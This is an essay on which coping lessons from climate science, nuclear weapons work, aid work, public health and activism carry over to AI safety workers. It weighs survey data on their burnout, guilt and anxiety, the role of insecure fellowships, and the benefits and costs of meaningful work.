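# Which coping lessons from high-stakes professions transfer to AI safety work

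## The professions compared and what it takes for a lesson to transfer

AI safety work is research, testing, policy and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Probably a few thousand people do this work, for four kinds of employer. The companies that develop the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in models and try to train it out. Governments run testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some nonprofits, such as METR, evaluate the companies' models from outside, and others draft policy or campaign. University groups also do research, often with students who later take jobs at the companies.

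The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, groups the risks of AI into three categories. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary errors to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses and people thinking less for themselves, come from wide adoption. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve quickly but evidence about the risks arrives slowly, so policymakers may lock in ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Safety workers face this dilemma every day. Fraud with AI-generated content is already happening, but full loss of control has not happened and may never happen.

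Human extinction is at the far end of the range. Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over that fear, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reported the warning that came with the resignation, that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Strain has also begun to show in staffing. Several employees of the AI Security Institute took leave for mental health reasons, according to Lee (2026) in *Are We Making a Monster?*, a Korean account of a *Financial Times* story.

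People in AI safety have shared coping advice for years. Scammell and DivineMango (2023) gathered a large collection of it, with stances ranging from Stoic acceptance to delight in the difficulty of the problem, and they warn that an approach that suits one person may be bad for another. The collection consists of people's accounts of what helped them, and nobody has shown from these accounts that the advice works. Some of the advice already comes from outside the field, such as a passage by C. S. Lewis on how to live under the atomic bomb, which Clara Collier read aloud at a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022.

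It makes sense for AI safety workers to borrow coping lessons from climate scientists, nuclear weapons scientists and arms controllers, humanitarian aid workers, public health staff and activists. These groups have worked under the threat of disaster for longer, and researchers have studied some of them carefully. But a habit that helped a nurse returning from a flood zone may do nothing for someone who tests AI models, and it takes some work to tell when it will help.

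### Three kinds of strain

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment from work and a sense of achieving little, caused by chronic stress at work. The World Health Organization defines it in nearly the same way, as exhaustion, cynicism about the job and reduced effectiveness, and classes it as an occupational phenomenon. It is not a medical diagnosis, as Nagarajan, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global estimate of burnout among the public health workforce*, though insomnia and depression are common among people who have it.

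Secondary traumatic stress means trauma-like symptoms, such as nightmares and intrusive images, that come from exposure to other people's suffering. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent, or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) also describes moral distress, which is milder than moral injury and arises when an institution's constraints leave a person almost no way to do what seems right.

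Three workers in a refugee camp might each be suffering from a different problem. The logistics officer has burnout. After a year of fourteen-hour days with too few trucks, she is worn out, no longer cares whether the convoy leaves on time and doubts that any of it matters. She never meets a patient, has no nightmares and has done nothing she regrets. The interpreter works reasonable hours but has secondary traumatic stress. He translates survivors' accounts of a massacre, and their memories now come to him at night. The coordinator is rested but has moral injury. She obeyed an order to close the feeding centre, turned families away at the gate and still cannot forgive herself. A month of leave might do the logistics officer a lot of good, but it would give the coordinator more time to think about the families she turned away.

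One person can have all of these problems at once. Aid workers may face threats to their own safety while also absorbing the trauma of the communities they serve, as Jachens (2019) observes in *Humanitarian Aid Workers’ Mental Health and Duty of Care*. The interpreter's problem is mostly absent from AI safety, because the feared catastrophe has no victims yet. Only staff who review violent or abusive material face something similar. The logistics officer and the coordinator both have plausible counterparts in AI safety.

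### The five professions

Of the professions compared, climate scientists have the daily routine most like that of AI safety researchers. They sit at desks, study projections of a catastrophe and watch governments respond slowly. Calabria and Marks reviewed about twenty papers on them. In one survey of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, 61% of 92 respondents reported anxiety, grief or distress because of climate change, and 21% said they felt it frequently. The survey went to 233 people, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. Calabria and Marks found no sign of mental illness, but none of the papers that dealt with emotions looked at mental health problems specifically. The reviewers think that interesting work that fits their values probably protects these scientists. Only seven of the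 papers contained original data, and three drew on the same collection of scientists' letters.

Nuclear weapons scientists, and the arms controllers who try to limit what those scientists build, are the closest moral match to people at AI companies. A weapons designer builds something dangerous and may sincerely believe that building it keeps the peace. There is no pooled burnout figure for this group, so the evidence comes from memoir and ethnography. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and then campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, later wrote about his decision to leave. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork among staff of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California in the 1980s and described how newcomers came to share a belief in deterrence that made the work feel right. Such accounts can show how a person reasoned and what a workplace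 taught its recruits. They can't show how common distress was, and people who write memoirs are seldom typical.

The evidence is much better for humanitarian aid workers. *The occurrence of and factors associated with mental ill-health* (Cameron, McCauley and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine studies with 3,619 participants and estimated that about 26% had burnout, 24% depression and 10% post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The PTSD estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 3% to 28%. Nearly all the studies measured people only once, but one followed international workers through a deployment. Burnout was 8.5% before they left, 21% when they came back and 19% at a later follow-up. Some people dropped out (212 took part at the start and 154 at the end), which may distort the numbers. Still, a rise of that size is hard to explain by the sort of person who volunteers. Exposure to traumatic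 events and chronic stress was associated with more distress, and support from the organisation with less depression and burnout.

Public health staff, as defined here, run health programmes, trace outbreaks and make policy, but do not treat patients directly. Nagarajan and colleagues pooled eight studies and found a burnout rate of 39%. The individual results ranged from 10.5% to 66%, and 39% is almost exactly their plain average, even though one American survey, which found 26%, supplied about 95% of the participants. Nagarajan and colleagues give a total of 215,787 participants, which matches the total if the subgroups of two American studies are counted twice; the eight samples add up to about 110,700. The studies also used different questionnaires, and the highest result came from a single-question measure. Burnout in public health is therefore common, but its actual rate is unknown.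 The reviewers had too few studies to analyse what raises or lowers it.

Activists often work unpaid, against opponents, for a change that may not come in their lifetime. Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, interviewed five people about their burnout and identified urgency and pressure as a main theme, under the heading "The earth is burning". Five interviews can show what that pressure feels like, but not how many activists feel it. Cox, in *How do we keep going*, traces burnout to a wider range of causes, including overwork, repression and the culture of movements themselves, based on reading, personal experience and, indirectly, some pilot interviews. Activism may also do people good. *The paradox of action*, a study of activism among Black women, treats meaning, community and a sense of agency as possible protection,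 and exhaustion and anxiety as possible harms.

The table compares AI safety with these professions. The columns on timing, visible results and responsibility describe the ordinary conditions of each job, and the last two columns are based on the research above.

| Profession | When the harm comes | Can workers see results? | Do they help cause the danger? | Main strain reported | Main protective factor reported |
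|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | Now, and worse over decades | Findings, yes; effects on policy, seldom | Hardly, beyond ordinary emissions | Calabria and Marks: anxiety, grief, distress | Interesting work that fits one's values (likely, untested) |
| Nuclear weapons scientists and arms controllers | Any day, or never | Weapons and treaties, yes; a war that did not happen, no | Scientists, yes; arms controllers, no | Moral doubt (memoirs only) | Shared belief in deterrence (ethnography only) |
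| Humanitarian aid workers | Now | Often, in people fed and treated | Rarely | Cameron and colleagues: burnout and depression, less often PTSD | Support from the organisation |
| Public health staff | Now in an outbreak, otherwise over years | Partly; case counts fall, but illness prevented leaves no trace | No | Nagarajan and colleagues: burnout | None the reviewers could analyse |
| Activists | Depends on the cause; climate activists feel it as immediate | Seldom, and late | Rarely | Lord and colleagues: burnout under urgency and pressure | *The paradox of action*: meaning, community, agency (possible) |
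| AI safety workers | Some harms now; catastrophe within years, later or never | Papers and tests, yes; a catastrophe prevented, no | Company staff, perhaps; others, less directly | Lee: anxiety and burnout (press report) | Not established |

No other row in the table fully matches AI safety. Like climate scientists, AI safety workers are far from any visible result, and those inside the companies share the weapons designers' problem of responsibility. Some also feel a distinct urgency because they hold short timelines, meaning that they expect AI able to transform or endanger the world within a few years, whereas climate scientists mostly think in decades. Borrowing lessons is awkward because the best evidence comes from aid work, which is probably the least similar of the five jobs, since aid workers meet the people they help. Weapons designers' moral position is the most similar, but the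 evidence from their laboratories is only anecdotal.

### How resources offset demands

Aid workers with more support from their organisation report less burnout. Occupational psychologists expect this and explain it with the job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues set out in 2001. The model is attractive because it applies to any job.

Job demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort and so strain the worker, such as a heavy workload, deadlines or painful conversations. Job resources are the parts that help the worker reach the job's goals, reduce that strain or allow the worker to learn. They include control over one's own tasks, useful feedback, helpful colleagues and a manager who listens.

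High demands and missing resources lead to burnout by separate routes. When demands stay high and people cannot recover between efforts, they end up exhausted. When resources are missing, people cannot meet their goals however hard they try, and they protect themselves by withdrawing, which is the detachment in burnout. *Work stress and burnout among young public health workers* summarizes the model as saying that a long mismatch between demands and resources gradually weakens a worker's ability to adjust.

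Later work on the model added the claim that resources reduce the strain demands cause. Suppose two people test AI models and both work sixty hours in the week before a release. One chooses which tests to run and hears afterwards what the company changed because of them. The other works down a list and hears nothing. If the claim is right, the same sixty hours strain the first tester less. This matters a great deal where an organization cannot reduce the demand itself. An aid agency cannot prevent an earthquake, and a nonprofit cannot postpone an AI company's release date, but either can change how much say and feedback its staff have.

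Researchers have found the two separate routes more consistently than the cushioning, so a manager should not count on feedback to make a sixty-hour week harmless. More than one kind of imbalance can also matter. The review by Cameron and colleagues includes a study of 282 aid workers, 53% of whom reported psychological distress. The study compared two related models, one based on demands, control and support and the other on whether rewards match effort. Together, the models identified distressed workers better than either did alone.

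A more serious limit is that Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues built the model to explain burnout, so it has little to offer the coordinator at the gate. Better feedback and a kinder manager might keep her from exhaustion, but she would still have turned the families away.

### Testing whether a lesson transfers

A coping lesson transfers when the way it helped in one profession can also work in another. There are four things to ask about each lesson.

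1. Did the practice help in the first profession, and how strong is the evidence?
2. By what mechanism did it help?
3. Do people in AI safety suffer from the same strain?
4. Does AI safety also have the conditions that the mechanism needs?

For most lessons, it is hard to show that the practice works even in the profession it comes from. The strongest evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns some workers to a practice and others to go without it. The next best would come from following the same people over time. Most research on these professions measures people only once and finds risk factors and protective factors, which are conditions that go with more or less distress whether or not they cause it. For example, younger aid workers report more burnout and depression than older ones. Cameron and colleagues suggest that experience may teach people to cope, or that the people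 who were suffering may have left, so that the older workers in the samples are the ones who could stand it. Similarly, support from employers may prevent burnout, or burnt-out people may judge their employers more harshly. The evidence on debriefing aid workers after a deployment is mixed, even though the practice has an obvious rationale.

The mechanism matters because most practices combine several things. A weekly meeting might help activists because they share their fears there, or because it is the one evening when nobody works. Someone who copies the meeting without knowing why it helps may copy the wrong part. The strain matters too, since few people who write AI policy need a remedy for nightmares after exposure to other people's trauma. The conditions can be missing even when the strain is identical.

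Suppose an agency that fights epidemics closes every outbreak with a small ceremony. The team looks at the curve of new cases falling to zero, then goes home for two weeks. Staff who attend report less exhaustion a month later than staff who skip it. The head of a team that tests AI models hears about this and wants to do the same after each release.

The evidence is thin, because the people who skipped the ceremony may have been the ones with too much work to come. It could have helped in at least two ways, by showing the staff that the emergency was over and by letting them rest. The testers are under much the same strain, since they also work long hours towards a date and reach it exhausted. But an outbreak ends, whereas after a release the next model is already in training. The testers would have no ending to mark, and some of them would resent the gathering. A manager could still arrange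 the two weeks off, which need only someone to cover the work. The head of the team would do better to drop the ceremony, try the leave, and ask people how exhausted they are before and after it.

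## Distress among AI safety workers and its likely causes

Hardly anyone has measured distress among AI safety workers. The main figures come from a small 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, and his team. Greenberg described the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers aimed at large global problems.

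### What Greenberg's survey found

The respondents worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a disaster about as bad), AI, animal welfare, or building effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez, who hosted the podcast, puts the sample at about 80 in a written summary. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had less than ten years of experience in their field.

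The team gave people a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six. Trouble switching off after work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the private fear of not being good enough for one's job) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer people chose loneliness or isolation (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), work-related relationship difficulties (28%) or fear of their own or other people's death (22%). Only about 9% brought up death when they described their challenges in their own words.

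About half (52%) said that these problems hurt their effectiveness at work at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg thinks people are struggling without having a disorder, which is plausible because a person can lie awake over work most nights, feel guilty every weekend and still not meet the criteria for either diagnosis.

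Some written answers convey the strain better than the percentages do. One respondent wrote that because the need in the world is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Another described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout with procrastination. But some people said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple of them complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for people it had helped. Such people had to choose "no difficulty" or skip the question, so the survey probably understates the work's benefits to mental health.

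Greenberg's team also asked respondents what had helped. Therapy, medication and talking with friends or family stood out as helpful among people who had tried them. Many respondents said they would advise newcomers to work at a sustainable pace, have friends outside the field and act at the first signs of burnout. This advice is sensible, but the survey didn't compare people who followed it with people who didn't.

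### What the percentages can and cannot show

The roughly 80 respondents were not a random sample. People chose whether to answer, and those with something to report about their mental health had more reason to spend time on a survey about it. Even if the sample had been random, the 68% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the figures for imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety would be too close to rank.

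Differences in who replies can distort a survey's results a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people see the invitation and 400 of them have trouble switching off. If 14% of those 400 reply, but only 4% of the other 600, the survey gets 56 people with the problem and 24 without it. The measured rate would be 70%, when the actual rate is 40%. The survey could also underestimate the rate, since exhausted people may ignore surveys and people who have already quit never receive the invitation.

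The published results also combine all the causes, so nobody outside the team can tell how the AI safety workers answered. Someone who investigates slaughterhouses sees suffering that is happening now, and her guilt may have little in common with that of someone who tests AI models. Splitting the sample by cause would be of limited help, because with 40 people in each group, a gap of less than about 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

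The 59% for burnout can't be compared directly with the rates in the previous section, about 26% for aid workers and 39% for public health staff. Most of the studies behind those rates used burnout questionnaires with a cut-off score, whereas Greenberg's respondents said whether they had some experience of burnout. Greenberg points out that the word means different things to different people, and someone who had a single bad period three years ago could reasonably have said yes.

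The comparison between complaints is more reliable, because the same people answered about all of them. Three times as many reported trouble switching off as reported fear of death, and self-selection is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The survey is therefore decent evidence that these problems exist in the field and that some are much more common than others, but it can't establish their rates among AI safety workers or their causes.

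### Leave and counselling at the AI Security Institute

Evidence also comes from a *Financial Times* story about the AI Security Institute, published on 22 September 2026. Lee recounts that several employees had received professional counselling or gone on leave. Four people familiar with the matter said the causes included the intense testing before each new generation of models is released and the speed of the technology, which was spreading faster than expected while its capabilities rose steeply.

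We can't calculate a rate from "several," and the people who talk to a newspaper about their workplace may be the unhappiest ones there. Still, going on leave is a bigger step than ticking a box on a questionnaire, so the story is a sign that some of the strain is serious. It is also about AI safety workers specifically, unlike Greenberg's figures.

The four people gave different kinds of causes. Testing against a release date creates deadline pressure, which accountants also face in the last weeks of the tax year, except that the AI companies set the date and the institute has to accept it. Fast-rising capabilities could wear testers down in two ways, and someone who says "it's all moving so fast" could mean either. Testers may find each model more frightening than the last, or they may simply have more to do, since a more capable model can do more dangerous things and each of those needs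 a test.

The content of the tests may add to the strain. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output by talking to it as a malicious person would. Someone might spend a working day posing as a poisoner or an abuser, thinking up what such a person would ask next and reading the replies. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that this work can harm testers' mental health and that employers should treat it as a matter of workplace safety. Testers could be harmed this way even if they don't expect human extinction and have secure jobs. But policy staff, campaigners and most researchers don't do this sort of testing, so it wouldn't affect them.

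### Catastrophe or working conditions

People disagree about whether distress across the AI safety field comes mainly from facing a possible catastrophe or from ordinary working conditions.

Those who attribute the distress to fear of an AI catastrophe can cite statements from insiders. After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told the BBC that the people still working there were frightened too. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, saw "a strong chance" that humanity would end in the near term unless AI development slows soon, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on months of conversations with dozens of people inside AI companies, who had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". Its reporters add that outsiders cannot check such vague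 warnings.

These reports are good evidence that many people in the industry are afraid. They are weaker evidence of burnout or guilt among safety workers, since a frightened person may sleep well and work happily, and not all the insiders worked on safety. Rodriguez got more relevant evidence from a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which patients compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down because disaster may be near. After some years this can turn into burnout. Therapists see only people who seek help, but their account does describe how fear can lead to exhaustion.

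In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, zsolt kelly bene argued that much of the distress may have ordinary causes rather than come from fear of what AI might do. AI safety has long hours, poor boundaries between work and life, competition for status and uncertain careers, and it attracts perfectionists. Many demanding professions have the same features and the same complaints. People in the field may also prefer to attribute their distress to the danger of AI because that explanation is more flattering. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of the explanation, though it could still be true. Employers also have a motive to favour it, because they can't be blamed for the danger of AI, whereas they could improve the contracts they offer.

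The most concrete evidence for this argument is the figures on insecure jobs. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which are paid research or training placements that often last 9 to 12 weeks, or three to five months. Programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026, plus about 300 in other kinds of work. By comparison, zsolt kelly bene cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time jobs at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. That estimate leaves out many people who do the work elsewhere.

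If 2,250 people each hold a twelve-week fellowship, spread over a year, about 520 of them are fellows at any given time. That is roughly one fellow for every two counted jobs, and the ratio would be lower if the count of jobs were complete. Comparing the year's total of fellowships with the number of year-round jobs would wrongly suggest that fellows outnumber staff two to one.

Fellows also have to compete repeatedly. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. About three quarters of its fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months, which in 2024 required winning an outside grant. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one such fellowship. About 80% of MATS alumni remain in AI safety, but some of them may be moving from one temporary post to the next.

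MATS followed one cohort of 18 people after their extension. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. With so few people, the figures could easily look different for another cohort. But MATS attributes the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions, and managers it interviewed in late 2025 described organisations that hire almost only senior people who need little supervision.

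None of this evidence shows how many people in the field have insecure work. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours has collected career data since 2024 but seems not to have published how many people have permanent jobs. A senior researcher with a high salary and shares in an AI company is in a very different position from a fellow making her third application of the year. Greenberg's sample was young and may include many fellows or hardly any.

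### The comparison with early-career academia

If ordinary conditions cause the distress, other young people in similar conditions should report it too. Early-career academics are an obvious comparison because they are ambitious, have passed several rounds of selection, and compete for few permanent posts.

The academic figures come from several studies. The journal *Nature* surveyed 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and about 7,600 postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate, in 2020. In 2021, Emily Satinsky and colleagues pooled earlier studies of PhD students, sixteen on depression and nine on anxiety. Two more studies covered 302 PhD students in Australia and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area.

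| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% have trouble | *Nature*, 2019: 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns; 49% report a long-hours culture |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | Australian study: 42% have frequent imposter thoughts, over 26% intense ones |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | Satinsky and colleagues: 17% have clinically significant symptoms |
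| Depression | 29% report depression or hopelessness | Satinsky and colleagues: 24% have clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% report loneliness or isolation | Berlin study: 24% are severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | *Nature*, 2020: 51% have considered leaving science over work-related mental health |

Hardly any row measures the same thing in both columns, so their apparent similarity is weak evidence that AI safety is just another high-pressure job for clever young people. For example, placing work–life balance among one's top five concerns is different from being unable to switch off. The anxiety figure for AI safety is three times the figure for academia only because "anxiety or worry" is a much lower bar than clinically significant symptoms.

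In the depression row, by contrast, Greenberg's 29% looks close to the PhD students' 24%, but his item includes hopelessness of any degree. He reported very few cases of clinical disorders, whereas about a quarter of the PhD students in the pooled studies had symptoms above a clinical threshold. That comparison suggests that the people working on existential risk and animal welfare are better off than PhD students, but it is also unreliable, because scoring above a threshold on a questionnaire is not the same as having a disorder, and the pooled studies differed widely.

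Even if AI safety and academia had identical rates of distress, the rates would not reveal the cause. Suppose half the people in each field are exhausted, and a fifth would be in any demanding job. In academia, insecurity might account for the remaining 30 percentage points. In AI safety, insecurity might account for 10 and dread of catastrophe for the other 20. The usual reply to the comparison is right that the causes could differ in this way. It holds that academics are distressed because of bad pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so equal distress there must come partly from the danger itself. The fellowship figures weaken this reply because they show that many people in AI safety also lack security, even if some fellowships pay well.

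Some of the distress may also come from the kind of person who enters each field. Both fields select for people who have done very well by pushing themselves hard, and a perfectionist who worries a lot might report imposter syndrome and guilt in any job.

The two causes are also hard to separate. Someone who expects disaster within a few years has a reason to work on Sunday. Colleagues who share that expectation may admire her for it, and others then work on Sunday so as not to look less committed. Greenberg describes this sort of competition over who can work hardest, and Rodriguez admitted on the podcast to wanting admiration as well as impact. The long hours in such a team are a working condition that the belief in catastrophe helped to create, so it may not be possible to say precisely how much of the exhaustion comes from each cause.

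### A study that could separate the causes

A useful study would compare AI safety workers who differ in either their working conditions or their fear of catastrophe, but not both. Researchers could ask several hundred workers about their contracts, their hours and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and give them a standard burnout questionnaire. Suppose that among people with permanent jobs, 30% of those with little fear of catastrophe and 35% of those with great fear are burnt out, while among people on short contracts the rates are 55% and 60%. Burnout would then be 25 percentage points higher among people on short contracts but only 5 points higher among those with great fear, which would favour working conditions as the explanation.

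Even in such a survey, burnout could be causing the fear, because exhausted people tend to see the future more darkly. It would be better to survey the same people every month or so and see how their distress changes after events that affect only their job security or only their fear of AI. When a fellow gets a permanent post, her job security improves immediately, but her view of AI probably stays the same. When a company releases a startlingly capable model, everyone's fears may rise that day while their contracts stay the same. Fellowship programmes could also compare applicants who narrowly won an extension with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be about equally afraid of AI.

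A comparison group from outside the field would also help. AI companies employ many engineers of similar age, pay and hours who don't work on safety. If they reported as much trouble switching off from work on the same questionnaire, the problem would seem less specific to safety work. Some of these engineers also fear an AI catastrophe, so the study would have to ask about that fear.

### Why the cause matters for choosing remedies

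If ordinary job conditions cause most of the harm, ordinary remedies such as longer contracts, predictable hours and clear standards for promotion should transfer best. A longer contract lets a postdoc stop applying for her next job and get on with her work, and it should help an AI safety fellow in the same way because she is in the same position. If dread causes most of the harm, a fellow will still be afraid after she gets a permanent job. She would need help living with a threat she cannot remove, and she may learn more about that from climate scientists or arms controllers than from university personnel staff.

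Universities have known about these problems for decades and have not solved them, so identifying the causes does not guarantee a solution. However, AI safety organisations could use academia's record of which measures people have tried, and how well they worked, to avoid repeating the failures.

On present evidence, ordinary working conditions probably account for much of the most common distress. Trouble switching off, imposter syndrome and burnout top Greenberg's list, and all three are common in jobs unrelated to catastrophic risk. Guilt is harder to attribute to working conditions, because people who believe that lives depend on their work have a particular reason to feel guilty about taking a day off. Fear of death and hopelessness are rarer, but better working conditions are unlikely to relieve them.

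Organisations can offer longer contracts and more reasonable hours before researchers settle whether working conditions or dread cause more of the distress. These changes are worth making even if dread is the larger cause. If staff then become less exhausted but stay just as frightened, that would also help managers see which problem remains.

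## Meaningful work as protection and as a source of strain

Besides better working conditions, AI safety workers may need help living with the danger itself. The belief that their work matters is one possible source of help, and most of them already have it. Calabria and Marks suspected that interesting work that fits their values protects climate scientists. But more than half of the people in Greenberg's survey reported guilt, even though most of them presumably thought their work was important.

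### How meaning helps under stress that will not go away

Psychologists used to divide coping into problem-focused coping, which changes the situation, and emotion-focused coping, which calms the feelings the situation causes. According to *Emotional reactivity to daily life stress in spousal caregivers*, problem-focused coping tends to help when people see the stress as changeable, and emotion-focused coping when they see it as beyond their control. The psychologist Susan Folkman, who helped develop this division in the 1980s, later added meaning-focused coping, in which people draw on their beliefs, values and deepest goals to find something worthwhile in a bad situation. This keeps them going while the situation stays bad.

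A man whose wife has dementia might book a nurse for Thursday afternoons, which is problem-focused coping. He might go for a run when she has asked the same question thirty times, which is emotion-focused coping. In the evening he might remember that he promised to look after her, and that she laughed at breakfast when he dropped the toast. These thoughts don't shorten his day or relax him much, but he may find it easier to get up the next morning.

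Folkman developed the idea through her team's research on men caring for partners with AIDS, which followed the men before and after their partners died. The carers were often distressed but also had good moments. *The stress can be unbearable* reports that carers who looked for the positive side of what they were doing had more of these moments, which helped them keep coping.

When ordinary coping fails to end the stress, the distress continues and the person turns to what she values. *Blessings or burdens*, a study of people in Asia who cared for dying relatives, lists five ways of doing this: finding benefits in the situation, reminding herself of them, setting goals that give her a sense of mastery, reordering her priorities, and giving ordinary events a positive meaning. All of these can produce positive emotions alongside the distress. Those emotions give her a break and restore some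 energy, and she goes back to the practical problems.

The strongest support comes from courses that teach people to have more positive emotions under stress. Judith Moskowitz, who worked with Folkman, and her colleagues based one partly on Folkman's theory and tested it in a randomized trial with people newly diagnosed with HIV. *Optimizing an App-Based Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stimulant Use* reports that those who took the course had fewer intrusive thoughts about HIV and more positive daily feelings, and that the effects grew over time. *Experience with an online positive psychology intervention for caregivers* reports that Moskowitz's team also found less depression and anxiety after a course for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. These courses teach several skills together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from meaning.

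Meaning also seems to relieve some strains but not others. In *Meaning Focused Coping*, Dieker and Qualls (2022) surveyed 219 people online who were caring for a parent or spouse with dementia. Those who used more meaning-focused coping felt less trapped in the role and more competent at it, but they were not reliably less overloaded. The survey can't show which came first, since people who feel less trapped may find it easier to see meaning in what they do. The overload result is unsurprising, though. A tester with sixty hours of work before a release may be glad to do it and still end the week exhausted.

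A man's care for his sick wife is worth giving even if she doesn't recover. An AI safety researcher who builds a test for dangerous models lacks that advantage, because she values the test mostly for the harm it might prevent, and she could be wrong about that. Reminding herself every evening that her work is important may make her feel better, but it may also make her slower to notice if it isn't. It is safer for her to find meaning in things that don't depend on the outcome, such as doing honest work or teaching a junior colleague.

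### What a sense of calling costs

A calling is work that a person feels meant to do, because it fulfils her or because she has a duty to do it. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work and identified more with their occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a high standard.

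The keepers with the strongest callings also tended to have the lowest salaries. Thompson told Brigham Young University, where he taught, that managers may pay such people less "because they know you won't quit". That is a guess, and it could equally be that keepers without a calling quit badly paid jobs, leaving the devoted ones on low pay. In either case, an employee who would do the work for less is easy to exploit. But the study linked callings to sacrifice, which is different from burnout, and some keepers may have thought the sacrifice was worth it.

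Duffy, Dik and colleagues (2018) list burnout, workaholism and exploitation by employers as possible harms of living out a calling, but the wider evidence is more positive. Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues (2023), in *Calling and the Good Life*, pooled 201 papers covering almost 186,000 people. People with stronger callings tended to report less strain, which included burnout, depression, anxiety and poor sleep (a correlation of −0.23 across 25 samples). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 43% of people with above-median callings would have above-median strain, compared with 57% of people with below-median callings. Callings that centre on duty to others, which are probably common in AI safety, had about the same correlation with strain as callings that centre on personal fulfilment.

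This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a calling usually harms people, but it is an average across samples that varied a great deal. In a new setting, Dobrow and colleagues would expect a correlation anywhere from −0.54 to +0.13, so in some workplaces the people with the strongest callings may be slightly more strained. Most of the studies measured people only once, and people may find it easier to feel called to a job when they are rested and satisfied. A simple correlation could also hide a pattern in which a moderate calling helps people and an extreme one hurts them. Surveys of current workers leave out people whose calling wore them out until they quit.

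Reviewers have cited the same 2017 study of Church of England ministers, by Clinton and colleagues, for opposite conclusions. Thompson and Bunderson (2018), in *Research on Work as a Calling…and How to Make It Matter*, list it as evidence that a calling improves sleep, whereas Dobrow and colleagues report that ministers with strong callings worked longer hours and slept worse as a result. Both effects could be real if a calling improves sleep directly but also worsens it by lengthening working hours.

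Researchers at AI companies earn far more than zookeepers, so an employer there is more likely to take advantage of their calling by asking for long hours than by underpaying them. Fellows' situation is closer to the zookeepers'. A fellow who thinks humanity's survival is at stake may accept a third short placement when she would have left any other field after the first. She may also have a calling that she cannot fully act on. According to Duffy and colleagues, the correlation between having a calling and living it is only about 0.5, partly because people lack opportunities to act on their calling. Thompson and Bunderson describe research in which people with a calling they could not live out had more regret and less satisfaction with life. Advising a fellow who can't find a permanent job to take comfort in the importance of the work could therefore easily make things worse.

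### Harmonious and obsessive passion

The Canadian psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion to explain why devotion to work helps some people and hurts others. He defines passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person loves, values and spends a lot of time on. A person with harmonious passion has taken up the activity freely, and it fits with the rest of her life. In obsessive passion, her self-esteem or other people's acceptance depends on the activity, so she feels compelled to do it and can't let it go.

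Two researchers might both love their work and stay late on Tuesday to finish an experiment, so a manager who counted their hours that day would see no difference between them. On Wednesday, one goes to choir practice and forgets about the experiment until morning. The other has dinner with a friend but checks the results under the table and is ashamed of having gone out.

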